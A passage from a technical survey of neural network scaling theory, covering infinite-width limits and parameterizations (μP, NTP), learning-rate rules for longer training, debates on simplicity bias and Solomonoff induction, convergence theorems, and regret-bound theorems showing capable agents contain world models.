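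Lauditi and colleagues suggest that the number of outputs is responsible. Their theory assumes this number stays fixed as width grows, but their language models had about 50,000 outputs, and one of the models had a width of only 768. They also analyzed a linear network whose number of outputs grows in proportion to its width, but only for a single training step. The largest eigenvalue still converged as the network widened, with a leading correction proportional to 1/ν. That formula applies when the layer is much wider than its input, so it gives limited reassurance about language models.

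### When extra width outruns the data

The amount of data can also limit how much width is useful. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (Nguyen and Barbier, 2026) studies students that learn from the noisy outputs of a teacher network with one hidden layer. The teacher's width is proportional to the input dimension d, and its i-th hidden unit is weighted by i^(−β).

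Their calculation, which is not rigorous but agrees with simulations, shows that the teacher's features become learnable one after another as the number of examples P grows. For β above 1/2, the number of learnable features is about

k = (P/d)^(1/(2β)),

until all of them are learnable. The lowest achievable error is proportional to kd/P. If β = 1, for example, four times as much data doubles the number of learnable features and halves the error.

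In experiments with a teacher of width 100, students trained with Adam did best at a width near k, and wider ones did worse on new data because they had started to fit noise in directions that the data could not determine. The students trained on the same noisy examples 10,000 times, so the result may not carry over to language models that see most of their data once.

Such results test what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis. It holds that practical networks approximate an infinitely large one, much as a grid approximates continuous space, and that finite size generally worsens performance while saving resources. In Nguyen and Barbier's setting, an ideal Bayesian learner with the teacher's full width achieves the lowest possible error. So although a narrow student that beats a wide one looks like a counterexample, the harm comes from how the wide student trains rather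 than from its width.

### Longer training needs smaller steps

Recent language models train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) gives figures of about 480 tokens per active parameter for Kimi K2, 650 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 700 for GLM-4.5. All three are open mixture-of-experts models, in which only some parameters are active for each token. Developers accept the extra training cost partly because a model with fewer active parameters is cheaper to run.

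The length of training affects the best learning rate even when μP transfers that rate across width. Apte trained mixture-of-experts models of widths 128, 256 and 512 for 5,000 steps, and a peak learning rate of 0.02 was at or near the best for all three. At width 256, Apte then compared runs of 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 steps. The best rate fell with the number of steps T in line with a rule from earlier work,

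η(T) = η(T₀) × (T/T₀)^(−1/3),

where T₀ is the length of the run used for tuning. Doubling the run lowers the best rate by about 21%, and a run eight times as long needs half the rate.

Apte checked the rule over a fourfold range of run lengths, then used it to set a learning rate of about 0.0048 for a run of about 376,000 steps, 75 times the tuning length. Apte didn't search for the best rate at that length. Zhou and colleagues' fitted formula gives the rule some independent support, because its exponent for tokens, −0.35, is close to the rule's −1/3.

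The rule shows that the fixed-step theory fits practice awkwardly. Suppose a developer increases a network's width n while keeping depth, batch size and tokens per parameter fixed. The number of parameters grows as n², so the number of steps does too, and the best base learning rate falls as n^(−2/3). In Yang and Hu's classification, μP with this extra factor is trivial, because the change in the network's function over any fixed number of steps goes to zero as n grows. But the actual run isn't trivial, because its number of steps grows faster than its learning rate shrinks.

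### Enlarging one model in three ways

A transformer of width 1,024 with 16 layers has about 0.2 billion parameters outside the embedding and output layers, by the usual estimate of 12n²L. In this example, it trains on 20 tokens per parameter in batches of 524,288 tokens. The table compares three ways of enlarging it with the batch size unchanged. The last two rows give the values from the cube-root rule and CompleteP, relative to the original model.

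| Quantity | Original | Width doubled | Width, depth and tokens doubled | Width and depth doubled, tokens × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 1,024 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Layers | 16 | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| Parameters | 0.2 billion | 0.8 billion | 1.6 billion | 1.6 billion |
| Tokens | 4 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
| Training steps | 7,680 | 7,680 | 15,360 | 61,440 |
| Depth / width | 1/64 | 1/128 | 1/64 | 1/64 |
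| Tokens / width | 3.9 million | 2.0 million | 3.9 million | 15.7 million |
| Tokens / parameter | 20 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Batch / width | 512 | 256 | 256 | 256 |
| Best base learning rate | 1 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.5 |
| Multiplier on each block | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Doubling only the width keeps the number of layers, tokens and steps fixed, as the width limits require, but changes all four ratios. Repeated doubling leads to the super-wide limit, in which depth/width and tokens/parameter both go to zero.

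Doubling width, depth and tokens together preserves depth/width and tokens/width. Under NTP, a plain network's features then keep changing, whereas they would freeze if only width grew. But tokens/parameter falls to a quarter of its original value, because the number of parameters grows eightfold. Keeping it at 20 requires eight times the original number of tokens, which quadruples tokens/width. Tokens/width and tokens/parameter can't both stay constant as this model grows, because the number of parameters per unit of width, 12nL, also grows.

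Doubling the batch size along with the width would preserve their ratio, which affects how well updates align with activations. It would also halve the number of steps, and so change the best learning rate again.

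## Does a very wide network choose among functions by simplicity?

A large network can usually fit its training data in many ways, most of which would do badly on new data. One explanation for why trained networks still generalize is that they favor simple functions. In 2021, researchers debated a version of this explanation on the Alignment Forum, a website for work on AI safety. Much of the debate depended on which infinite-width limit describes real networks.

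### Drawing networks at random

Chris Mingard and colleagues had argued that SGD behaves much like random sampling. If we repeatedly draw a network's weights at random until they fit the training data, the probability of getting a particular function that fits is proportional to its share of the random initializations, also called its volume in parameter space. On their account, SGD finds these functions with roughly the same probabilities. If simple functions have much larger shares than complicated ones, the trained network will probably compute a simple one.

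*NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, a post in that debate, objected that this account leaves out feature learning. Under the usual initialization, the functions of very wide random networks follow Neal's Gaussian process. Keeping only the draws that fit the data is then Gaussian process regression, which uses a fixed kernel and leaves the distribution of what the hidden units compute unchanged. The post therefore doubted that the result would extend to complex tasks. Gaussian processes had performed about as well as SGD on simple problems but tended not to match it on harder ones.

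Lee and colleagues showed that even in the kernel regime, training generally matches random sampling exactly only if just the output layer is trained.

### Two claims about volume

A commenter asked why the Gaussian process couldn't itself favor simple functions. In reply, the author separated two claims that are easy to confuse:

- Every function with a large volume is simple.
- Every simple function has a large volume.

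The first follows from a general result called the Levin bound. Let P(f) be the share of random initializations that compute f, and let C(f) be its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Given a description of the network and its initialization, a program can rank all the functions by their shares and give shorter codes to those with larger shares. The code for f then has about log₂(1/P(f)) bits, so

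C(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + c,

where c is roughly the length of the description of the network. A function with a share of 1/1,024, for instance, has a complexity of at most about 10 bits plus c. This argument uses no special property of neural networks. It works for any map from parameters to functions that has a short description.

The second claim is the one that would guarantee good predictions. The model for such guarantees is Solomonoff induction, an idealized Bayesian method that considers all computer programs as hypotheses and gives shorter ones more weight. Suppose a learner predicts yes-or-no labels by a vote among all functions that agree with the data so far, weighted by their shares. Each mistake then rules out at least half of the remaining weight. If the true function has a share of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the learner can therefore make at most 100 mistakes, however many examples it sees. If the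 share is 2^(−1,000,000), the bound is a million mistakes. The condition sought in the post is therefore a share of at least e^(−βC) for every function of complexity C, with a fixed constant β.

The Levin bound can't guarantee that every simple function has a large share, because it only limits how large a share can be. A network that could learn only linear functions would satisfy the bound, even though many simple functions would have a share of zero. Mingard and colleagues found in experiments that some simple functions have large shares, but this doesn't show that all of them do.

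The author strongly suspected that the second claim is false for the kernel limits, but knew of no formal treatment. A counting argument gives an example for squared error. Let the inputs be strings of 30 bits, and let the target be the parity of 10 particular bits, which is +1 if an even number of them are ones and −1 otherwise. There are about 30 million ways to choose the 10 bits, so specifying one of these functions takes only about 25 bits on top of a short program for parity. Any two of these functions are uncorrelated over all inputs. With N training examples, kernel regression predicts with a weighted sum of N functions K(·, ξᵢ), which don't depend on the target. Averaged over the possible targets, such a sum can account for at most N/30,000,000 of the target's variance, so a million examples would explain at most about 3%.

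Kernel regression falls far short of Solomonoff induction on some simple functions, such as parity. Real networks may not come any closer, since gradient descent also has great difficulty learning parity.

### Wentworth's objections

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, questioned whether the kernel limit rules out feature learning. He asked why the hidden units can't change during training if the output can. The author answered with the usual one-step calculation, which shows that the change in each hidden unit vanishes as the width n grows. Wentworth replied that one training step proves little. The author pointed out that the proof by Jacot and colleagues covers any number of steps, and Wentworth accepted this.

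Wentworth then suggested that the relevant features might be combinations of units. The author agreed that some combinations change by order one, such as the one that weights each unit by its effect on the output, but argued that almost all others don't. Wentworth expected principal component analysis, which finds the combinations that vary most across inputs, to pick out the ones that had changed.

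The principal components of the activations depend on the inner products between activation vectors. These equal nF, where n is the width and F is Yang and Hu's feature kernel, which stays fixed in the kernel limit. At width 10,000, activations vary by about 100 along the leading components, while training shifts them by only about 1 along the combination of neurons that changes. Principal component analysis of the trained network would therefore return the components of the random network.

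Wentworth got the author to concede that pretraining allows some transfer learning in a kernel network. It gives the network a different starting function, which can speed up training on a new task and affect which of many possible solutions the network reaches. The author called this the minimal amount of transfer. Suppose a network has learned a function g. If the new target is also g, the network's error starts at zero, but if the new target is −g, the error starts twice as large as it would from the zero function, so pretraining hurts. A network that had learned useful features could use them for either target by changing the sign of its output weights.

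Wentworth also thought that kernel models seemed to capture everything important about performance on the original task. If they did so without learning features, then features would have nothing to do with good performance, which Wentworth found implausible. The author cited a study in which networks trained by SGD were more accurate than solutions based on their initial tangent kernels, by 0.5% on MNIST, 13% on CIFAR and 18% on a subset of ImageNet. Making the networks much wider narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Wentworth then moved moderately toward the author's view.

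Another question in the thread was whether ordinary networks should stop learning features as they grow. The author replied that depth usually grows along with width, so the kernel limit doesn't apply.

### Random sampling under a smaller scaling

The objection so far concerns only the Gaussian process limit, but the random-sampling account has a different problem in stable limits that learn features. Yang and Hu showed that these limits start from the zero function and follow a deterministic path, so the zero function has the entire volume and every other function has none. The shares of volume therefore can't explain which function training finds.

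At finite width the shares aren't exactly zero, and a small example shows what happens to them. Take a linear network with one hidden layer and input 1, so that

f = m Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ,

with independent standard Gaussian weights. The multiplier m is 1/√n under NTP and 1/n under the mean-field parameterization, which is equivalent to μP here. Suppose that the target is 1.

One way to learn from this example is ordinary Bayesian updating, which allows for noise in the target. If the output has prior variance s and the noise has variance σ², the updated mean is s/(s + σ²). Another way is to discard every random network whose output isn't almost exactly 1. The table gives approximate results for both methods at width 10,000.

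| Quantity | m = 1/√n | m = 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| Typical size of the initial output | 1 | 0.01 |
| Mean output after Bayesian updating, with σ² = 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Correlation of uᵢ and vᵢ among networks with output 1 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| How the share of networks with output near 1 depends on width | Constant | Falls as e^(−0.38n) |

With m = 1/n, Bayesian updating barely moves the output away from zero, and moves it even less as the network gets wider. Gradient descent in the same parameterization can reach the target at any width, so it can't be sampling from the Bayesian posterior.

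Discarding the random networks that don't fit gives a different result. An output of 1 requires the products uᵢvᵢ to average 1/(nm), which is 0.01 with the larger multiplier and 1 with the smaller. The networks that fit have almost the same hidden units as any other random network if the multiplier is the larger one. With the smaller multiplier, uᵢ and vᵢ are strongly correlated in the networks that fit, so their hidden units differ from those of a typical random network. But networks that fit with the smaller multiplier are extremely rare, making up only about 10⁻¹⁷ to 10⁻¹⁶ of random networks even at width 100.

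For classification, it matters whether a network must produce outputs of a certain size or only put each example in the right class. Multiplying the output by a positive constant never changes its sign, so the share of random networks that produce each pattern of classes is the same with the NTP and μP multipliers. If only the classes count, random sampling therefore gives the same predictions under both. Gradient descent learns features under μP but not under NTP, so random sampling can't exactly describe the result of training in both cases.

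### Priors that follow the parameterization

μP networks can still be treated in a Bayesian way if the prior changes with the scaling. *σ Transfer* (Bergna, Ruiz Mazo and colleagues, 2026) derives such a prior for the Laplace approximation, which estimates how uncertain a trained network's predictions are by placing a Gaussian distribution around its weights. The spread of this Gaussian depends partly on a prior variance, which is usually the same for every weight.

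Under μP, a fixed prior variance on the weights can make the uncertainty in the output grow without bound as the network widens. In a shallow network f(ξ) = Σᵢ Vᵢφ(Uᵢξ) of width n, with output weights of size 1/n, the derivative of the output is of order one with respect to each Vᵢ and about 1/n with respect to each Uᵢ. The squared derivatives add up to about n for the output weights and 1/n for the input weights, or 10,000 and 0.0001 at width 10,000. If we divide the prior variance of the output weights by n and multiply that of the input weights by n, both contributions to the output variance become order one. These are the same factors as in μP's effective learning rates.

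Bergna and colleagues similarly rescale the prior layer by layer. They prove that the resulting prior kernel converges for ReLU networks after a fixed number of μP training steps. The best overall strength of the prior then transfers from narrow networks to wide ones. On MNIST, reusing the strength chosen at width 128 in a network of width 4,096 raised the loss by only 0.002. This prior describes the uncertainty around an already trained network, so it doesn't explain why training found that network's function.

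In *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks*, Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026) examine what prior over functions training implies. In the kernel regime, gradient descent with very small steps and squared-error loss ends at the solution closest to the initial weights. Adding a vanishingly small penalty on the squared distance from those weights therefore doesn't change the result. This penalty corresponds to a Gaussian process prior over functions. Whittle and colleagues prove that when features change during training, even a vanishingly small penalty can change which solution training reaches.

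Gradient descent on a nonlinear model may not end at the solution closest to its starting point. An example is the model f(x) = θ₁θ₂x, trained to output 1 at x = 1. Starting from (2, 0), gradient descent keeps θ₁² − θ₂² constant and ends near (2.06, 0.49), while the closest solution is near (2.11, 0.47). For the linear model f(x) = (θ₁ + θ₂)x, gradient descent from the same point does end at the closest solution, (1.5, −0.5). All solutions of this nonlinear model compute the same function, but in a larger network, solutions that agree on the training data can differ on other inputs.

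Whittle and colleagues replace the straight-line distance with the distance along the curved surface that training follows. They call the corresponding prior over functions a Riemannian Gibbs Process. It reduces to a Gaussian process in the kernel regime, so the Gaussian prior is specific to networks whose features stay fixed. The new prior favors functions close to the starting point along this surface, which are not necessarily those with the shortest programs.

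### Later comparisons with Solomonoff induction

In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Lucius Bushnaq, Kaarel Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob discuss Bushnaq's informal argument that neural networks approximate Solomonoff induction. He argues that many different weight settings can compute the same simple function, so simple functions take up exponentially more of parameter space, and that SGD approximates Bayesian learning over that space using little compute. Vaintrob objects that SGD can find only solutions reachable through a series of local improvements, which excludes, for example, the most compressed solution to parity. Bushnaq agrees and calls his argument a simplified first approximation.

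According to rough calculations in a comment on the discussion about scaling, learning Boolean functions in the Gaussian process limit amounts to fitting a weighted sum of parities, which is more like fitting a polynomial than searching for a short program. The commenter warned that the calculations could be wrong, but the counting argument for parity supports the same conclusion. The commenter also suggested, as a useful test, that a correct explanation based on Solomonoff induction should contain something that stops it from applying equally in the Gaussian process limit.

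Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, made part of the argument rigorous. Consider a Bayesian learner with a prior over a network's weights, and compare it with any fixed weight setting w*. Over N examples, the learner's total prediction error in bits is at most

C(w*, ε) + Nε + (total error of w*).

Here C(w*, ε) is −log₂ of the fraction of the prior's volume whose functions give log-probabilities within ε of those given by w* on every possible input. This generalizes the mistake bound above. It doesn't assume that new examples resemble the old ones, so it also covers changes in the type of data.

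Bushnaq proves the bound for a uniform prior and notes that the proof also works for others, such as Gaussians. The bound therefore holds under any scaling, including one that leads to the kernel limit, so it fails the commenter's test. The scaling affects the bound only through the size of C. In the linear example above, requiring an output near 1 takes a fixed number of bits under NTP, but about 0.54 bits per hidden unit with the smaller multiplier, or 5,400 bits at width 10,000. A larger C weakens the guarantee, but the learner may still generalize well.

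Connecting the bound with Solomonoff induction would require showing that C is small for every function with a short program, which is the same as the second claim about volume. Bushnaq states a version of this as a conjecture and considers it likely false for arbitrary architectures. For instance, the proof of the bound would also apply to a family of polynomials, and there is little reason to expect a uniform prior over polynomials to behave like a uniform prior over programs. Bushnaq had hoped to prove the conjecture for transformers that write out intermediate steps, since these can simulate a computer with limited time and memory. The difficulty was keeping the unused weights from disturbing the simulation, whatever their values. Attempts so far have left a factor greater than 1 in front of the program length.

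A commenter on the 2026 post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* thought it "probably pretty false" that Bayesian learning generalizes well with the prior scaling that gives a Gaussian process, and wanted a theory that could distinguish between differently scaled Gaussian priors. The commenter expected to be able to prove a generalization result with Vaintrob for some smaller scalings, perhaps only for weights that meet a robustness condition, but the proof was unfinished and unpublished. The commenter also argued that the relevant measure of simplicity is the size of the circuit needed to compute a function, not the length of a program.

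A broader hypothesis, common among researchers who study the inner workings of networks, is that deep learning searches for simple programs that explain the data. One piece of evidence is that small transformers trained on addition modulo 113 first memorize the training examples, and much later develop a trigonometric algorithm that also works on new ones. Because this structure forms during training, the hypothesis doesn't need a Gaussian process prior and avoids the objection from 2021. But it lacks a comparable guarantee, because nobody has explained in general what it means for continuous weights to contain a particular program, or how gradient descent finds simple ones efficiently.

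Some versions of the hypothesis attribute the preference for simple programs mainly to the map from weights to functions, and treat the details of optimization as secondary. This map can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't determine whether a network learns features. In the student-teacher experiment by Chizat and colleagues, every run used the same map, and the size of the starting weights determined whether the hidden units moved.

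## Do arguments that larger models approach the optimum assume a particular limit?

Theorists can often prove what a perfect predictor or a perfect agent would be like, even when they can prove little about real systems. Some arguments about future AI rely on such proofs. Larger models perform better, the reasoning goes, so large enough models should resemble the perfect system. Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

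- A model's loss falls as the model gets larger.
- The value it falls toward is the optimum, meaning the lowest loss that any system could achieve.
- Whatever is true of an optimal system is nearly true of any system whose loss is close to the optimum.

People rarely state all three. One of the clearest examples comes from the discussion forum LessWrong. *Selection Theorems* (Wentworth, 2021), posted there, proposed a research programme on which internal structures natural selection, machine learning or economic competition tend to produce. In a review of the post, a user called DragonGod was most excited about properties that optimization selects for in the limit, writing, "Properties proven to emerge in the limit become more robust with (increasing) scale."

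The limit in these arguments is ever stronger optimization for some objective, while scale usually refers to larger models. Connecting the two requires assuming that the loss keeps falling toward the optimum as models grow, without leveling off above it.

DragonGod supported the idea with an analogy to the theory of algorithms, where statements about very large inputs are often easier to prove than statements about a particular size. The example was that any method that sorts k items by comparing pairs needs at least log₂(k!) comparisons in the worst case. But this bound holds for lists of any length. Sorting ten items, for instance, takes at least 22 comparisons in the worst case, and proving this doesn't require taking a limit. The example therefore supports a different kind of theorem, one that applies directly to finite systems.

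Other writers on scale make weaker claims. Lavie and colleagues, for instance, say that scaling laws suggest performance keeps improving with scale, which is only the first premise of the argument. Wentworth's programme doesn't depend on the argument either, since a theorem about selection need not involve model size.

### Where a falling loss is heading

Even a perfect predictor of text would have a positive loss, because text is partly unpredictable. That loss is the optimum, and nobody knows its exact value for natural language. A model's loss that keeps falling must converge, because it can't fall below the optimum, but it could converge to a higher value.

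In an invented example, a developer can widen the same architecture by either of two scaling rules. Under rule A the loss at width n is 2.0 + 10/√n, and under rule B it is 1.8 + 20/√n.

| Width n | Loss under rule A | Loss under rule B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.00 | 3.80 |
| 400 | 2.50 | 2.80 |
| 2,500 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 10,000 | 2.10 | 2.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.01 | 1.82 |
| Limit | 2.00 | 1.80 |

Both losses fall as width increases, so the first premise holds under either rule. The losses cross at a width of 2,500 and approach different floors, so at most one floor can be the optimum. If the optimum is 1.7, neither floor equals it, and the loss under rule A always stays at least 0.3 above it.

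A floor is also hard to estimate from measurements. The curve 1.8 + 5.78/n^0.341 agrees with rule A at widths 100 and 2,500 and differs from it by less than 0.05 in between, but its floor is 0.2 lower. Someone with a few noisy measurements in this range could easily get the floor wrong by enough to matter to the argument.

The first premise can also fail, since some networks get worse as they widen under NTP. Even perfectly regular improvement does not by itself establish the floor of the loss. Claiming that the loss approaches the optimum requires either a theorem about the limit of the scaling rule in use or an estimate of its floor.

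### Measuring the cost of a parameterization

Kalra and Barkeshli estimated such floors for their transformers. At the best learning rate for each width, the formula they fitted reduces to L∞ + An^(−α), which is the form of the two invented curves. Papers on scaling laws often call the constant L∞ the irreducible loss, as if it belonged to the data. Kalra and Barkeshli fit it separately for each parameterization, because different parameterizations may have different floors. They define the asymptotic loss gap as

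R = L∞ − (the lowest L∞ of any parameterization).

In the invented example, rule B has a gap of zero and rule A has a gap of 0.2.

With a fixed number of training steps, weight decay affected the gap much more than the choice between SP and μP. When Kalra and Barkeshli increased weight decay, the gap grew from about 0.01 to about 1 across the parameterizations. If cross-entropy is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, a gap of 1 means the model gives the correct token a probability about 2.7 times lower, on a geometric average, than the best model would.

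The penalty for weight decay disappeared when the training data grew with the model, at 20 tokens per parameter. The gap was then near zero for most parameterizations, and the exceptions were two whose training was unstable. The floor therefore depends on the whole method of scaling up a model, including the amount of training data, not just on how the initial weights and learning rates change with width.

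The near-zero gaps support the view that parameterization matters little for loss when developers scale data and width together. But a gap of zero only means that a parameterization does as well as the best one tested. All of them used the same kind of transformer, optimizer and dataset, so any loss they had in common would cancel out of the comparison. The test also left out parameterizations that lead to the kernel limit, since the learning rate for the hidden matrices scaled in the same way throughout. The floors are also extrapolations from fairly small models.

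### Does training find the optimum in the infinite-width limit?

A theorem showing that training finds the best possible network in the limit could support the argument better than an extrapolation. Chizat and Bach proved a result of this kind for networks with one hidden layer in the mean-field limit. Chen, Yang and colleagues later proved one for deep multilayer perceptrons under μP in *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025).

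The idea is to look at what it takes for training to stop. When a network trains on its whole dataset at once, one step changes the output weights in proportion to

Σᵢ χᵢ x(ξᵢ),

where x(ξᵢ) is the vector of last-layer features for training input i, and χᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output for that input. If the weights have stopped changing, this sum must be zero. It could be zero for a bad reason. Suppose two inputs have identical features but different targets, and the network's errors on them are +1 and −1. The two terms cancel and the output weights stay put, although both answers are wrong.

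This can't happen if the feature vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. The sum is then zero only if every χᵢ is zero. Chen and colleagues prove that under μP the features of the training inputs stay linearly independent in every layer and at every step, even though training moves them far. So if the weights stop changing, the network has reached a global minimum of the training loss.

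The theorem needs some conditions on the data, which hold with probability 1 for inputs drawn from a continuous distribution. It also needs a smooth activation function such as tanh, the sigmoid or SiLU. The theorem doesn't cover ReLU, although ReLU networks behaved similarly in experiments.

The more important condition is that training converges. Chen and colleagues don't prove that it does, and they give no rate at which it would. For cross-entropy loss, their result implies that the weights never come to rest. The slope σ(f) − y is never exactly zero while the logits are finite, so the sum can't vanish. The loss may still approach its minimum as the logits grow, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

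Like μP networks, networks in the kernel limit can reach a minimum of the training loss, because their frozen random features are linearly independent too. Earlier proofs that wide networks reach zero training loss relied on this independence. Under μP, the features can also change without losing it. Chen and colleagues checked both properties in small networks trained on ten CIFAR-10 images, at widths from 8 to 4,096. At large widths, only the μP networks had features that changed substantially and stayed diverse. Features hardly moved under SP and NTP, and they collapsed toward one another when every layer after the first was scaled by 1/n.

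Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, proved convergence for finite-width networks under SP and NTP. They study continuous training with squared-error loss, adding random noise and a pull toward zero on the weights. The parameter β is the inverse temperature, so a larger β means less noise.

Tsipory and colleagues use noise to keep the distribution of the weights from drifting too far from the initial distribution, even while individual weights move a lot. Events that were extremely unlikely at initialization, such as a nearly singular tangent kernel, therefore remain unlikely throughout training. Noise normally makes proofs of this kind harder, because it drives the weights away from their initial values, and most earlier proofs require the weights to stay nearby.

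They show that the expected training loss falls exponentially fast toward a floor. For P training examples and a wide enough network, the floor is at most about P/β for a shallow network under SP and P²/β for a deep one, up to constants. Less noise (larger β) lowers the floor but requires more width, because the width has to exceed βP by a logarithmic factor. To bring the loss below a fixed target, a shallow network therefore needs a width of about P² and a deep one about P³. With only 1,000 training examples, these widths are about a million units per layer for the shallow network and a billion for the deep one, both far more than in GPT-3.

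The floor stays above zero as long as the noise continues. For shallow networks, Tsipory and colleagues also prove that the loss can go to zero if the noise stops after a certain time. They could not extend their method to the mean-field parameterization, so the theorem doesn't cover the scaling under which features are known to change in the limit. In their experiments with a shallow SP network, however, noisy training moved the network well away from its initial tangent kernel.

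### A perfect score on the training data

Both theorems concern the loss on a fixed set of training examples, but the argument from scale depends on the loss on new data. Tsipory and colleagues allow any bounded labels, including random ones, so their networks can learn to reproduce the results of coin tosses. Such a network has a nearly optimal training loss but predicts new tosses no better than chance.

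They use this fact to explain why their theorem can't hold with much more noise. An earlier result bounds the difference between training loss and loss on new data at order √(β/P). If β grew more slowly than P, this difference would vanish as the dataset grew. A network that could still fit random labels would then also predict the random labels of new examples, which is impossible. So a theorem that guarantees low training loss on any labels can't hold at noise levels that also guarantee a similarly low loss on new data.

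The kernel limit can fit its training set exactly, but in tests by Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, its error on new images fell more slowly with added data than a finite network's did. Chen and colleagues leave performance on new data to future work.

A language model's loss during a single pass through its training data is close to its loss on new data, because it hasn't seen the text before. But language models are far from the situation the theorems describe, because they train on many more tokens than they have parameters and never come close to fitting every token exactly. So neither theorem can show that the floor of a language model's scaling law is the optimum.

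### What a nearly optimal loss guarantees

If a model does come close to the optimum on new data, the third premise follows mathematically for predictions. With cross-entropy loss, the amount by which a model's loss exceeds the optimum equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. By Pinsker's inequality, if this excess is ε, the probabilities that the model assigns to any set of next tokens differ from the true ones by at most √(ε/2) on average. For example, an excess of 0.02 limits the average difference to 0.1.

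The guarantee covers the average loss on the kind of text used to measure it. If a type of input makes up one token in a million, an excess loss of 10 on those tokens adds only 0.00001 to the average.

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) studied a case in which the optimum is known. They wanted to train networks to imitate Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run exactly, so they generated training data by running random programs on a simple universal computer with limits on memory, running time and output length. The best possible predictor of this data is a computable version of Solomonoff induction.

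They prove that the frequencies in the data converge to this version as the number of samples grows. To extend the result to the network, they assume that the network can represent the ideal predictor and that the learning algorithm can find it. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions "unrealistic" and say that the network's convergence follows from them "tautologically". The proof explicitly assumes that training approaches the optimum, so it doesn't support that claim.

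These arguments give a reason to expect larger networks to get closer to the optimum. The most direct way to simulate a program for s steps takes about s layers, and simulating many programs in parallel takes width, so "bigger networks would better approximate stronger SI approximations" (SI is Solomonoff induction). This argument concerns what larger networks can represent. The parameterization affects whether training finds those representations as the networks grow. Under NTP, for example, a very wide network of fixed depth ends up with a kernel method's solution, whatever programs its weights could encode.

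Grau-Moya and colleagues measured the benefit of size by training five kinds of network in three sizes, increasing width and depth together. On data from random programs, larger models generally predicted better. All of them beat a benchmark calculated from the length of the program that produced each sequence, but this benchmark is loose, so their distance from the optimum is unknown. The learning rate was 0.0001 for every size. With only three sizes and one learning rate, the experiment can't show where the improvement would end.

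On a simpler kind of data, the researchers could measure the distance from the optimum because a known algorithm predicts the sequences optimally. Each symbol in these sequences depends on a varying number of the symbols before it. The largest transformer matched the algorithm on sequences of 256 symbols, the length used in training, and so did the largest LSTM, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the LSTMs did best and the transformers failed. Two models can therefore nearly match the optimum on the data they trained on and still behave very differently on other data.

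### Theorems about systems that are merely good

One can avoid the question of where scaling leads by proving something about every system that performs well enough, whatever its size. Not every selection theorem does this. LessWrong's *Selection Theorems* page points out that such a theorem can describe a property of optima without mentioning any selection process. In its example, if an agent with internal states uses a strategy that isn't a good compromise between several goals, some other strategy is better in every respect. We might then expect the better strategy to be selected, but the theorem doesn't prove this, and the expectation has the same weakness as the premise that training finds the optimum.

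Theorems with a regret bound don't need that expectation. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal and acts in an environment. A goal is either a sequence of up to G subgoals, such as reaching certain states in a certain order, or a choice between such sequences. The agent meets the regret bound if, for every such goal, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, for example, it succeeds at least 90% as often as the best agent.

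Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to another given state. Richens and colleagues prove that one can calculate an estimate of P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((G − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method is to offer the agent bets. One goal might be to bet in advance on whether the action will lead to the target state more than 30 times in 100 tries, then make the tries and win the bet. If P is 0.3, a good agent switches sides when the threshold is near 30, so we can find P by varying the threshold and seeing where the agent switches.

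For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and G = 101, the error is at most 0.075. Making the goals 100 times as long reduces this bound to about 0.0075. If an agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one, the bound for G = 101 is 0.22, so even this agent must have information about its environment. The bound is weak for rare events. With P = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and G = 101, it is about 0.015, which is larger than P, so the agent need not know that the event can happen.

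Richens and colleagues stress that this holds for any such agent "regardless of the details of its training and architecture". The formula does not include width or parameterization. The theorem does require an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, and laws that do not change over time. The agent must always make the same choice in the same situation, and it must plan ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at goals that concern only the next state without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities.

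The requirement that the agent do well on every goal is strict, but the method seems to work even when agents don't meet it. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The average error of the recovered probabilities still fell roughly as 1/√G.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces this condition with a bound on average regret, and allows agents that choose at random. The proof rests on a short calculation about a single bet. Suppose that the better side wins with probability 1/2 + m and the other side with probability 1/2 − m. An agent that picks the worse side with probability w has a regret of

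w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

If the better side of a bet wins 75% of the time, an agent with 2% regret picks the worse side at most 3% of the time. If the better side wins 51% of the time, an agent could toss a coin and still keep its regret within 2%. An agent's performance can therefore show what it knows only if the tests include enough bets that are far from even.

The guarantee is also weaker with averages. In Richens and colleagues' formula, the error goes to zero as the goals get longer. Nayebi's bound includes a term proportional to the average regret that remains however long the goals are, because an agent with a good average can still be badly wrong about a few transitions.

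Nayebi also covers agents that see only part of their environment, a case that Richens and colleagues had left open. If two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite bets, an agent that doesn't distinguish them in memory must bet badly after at least one of them. An agent with low regret must therefore remember whatever distinguishes such histories.

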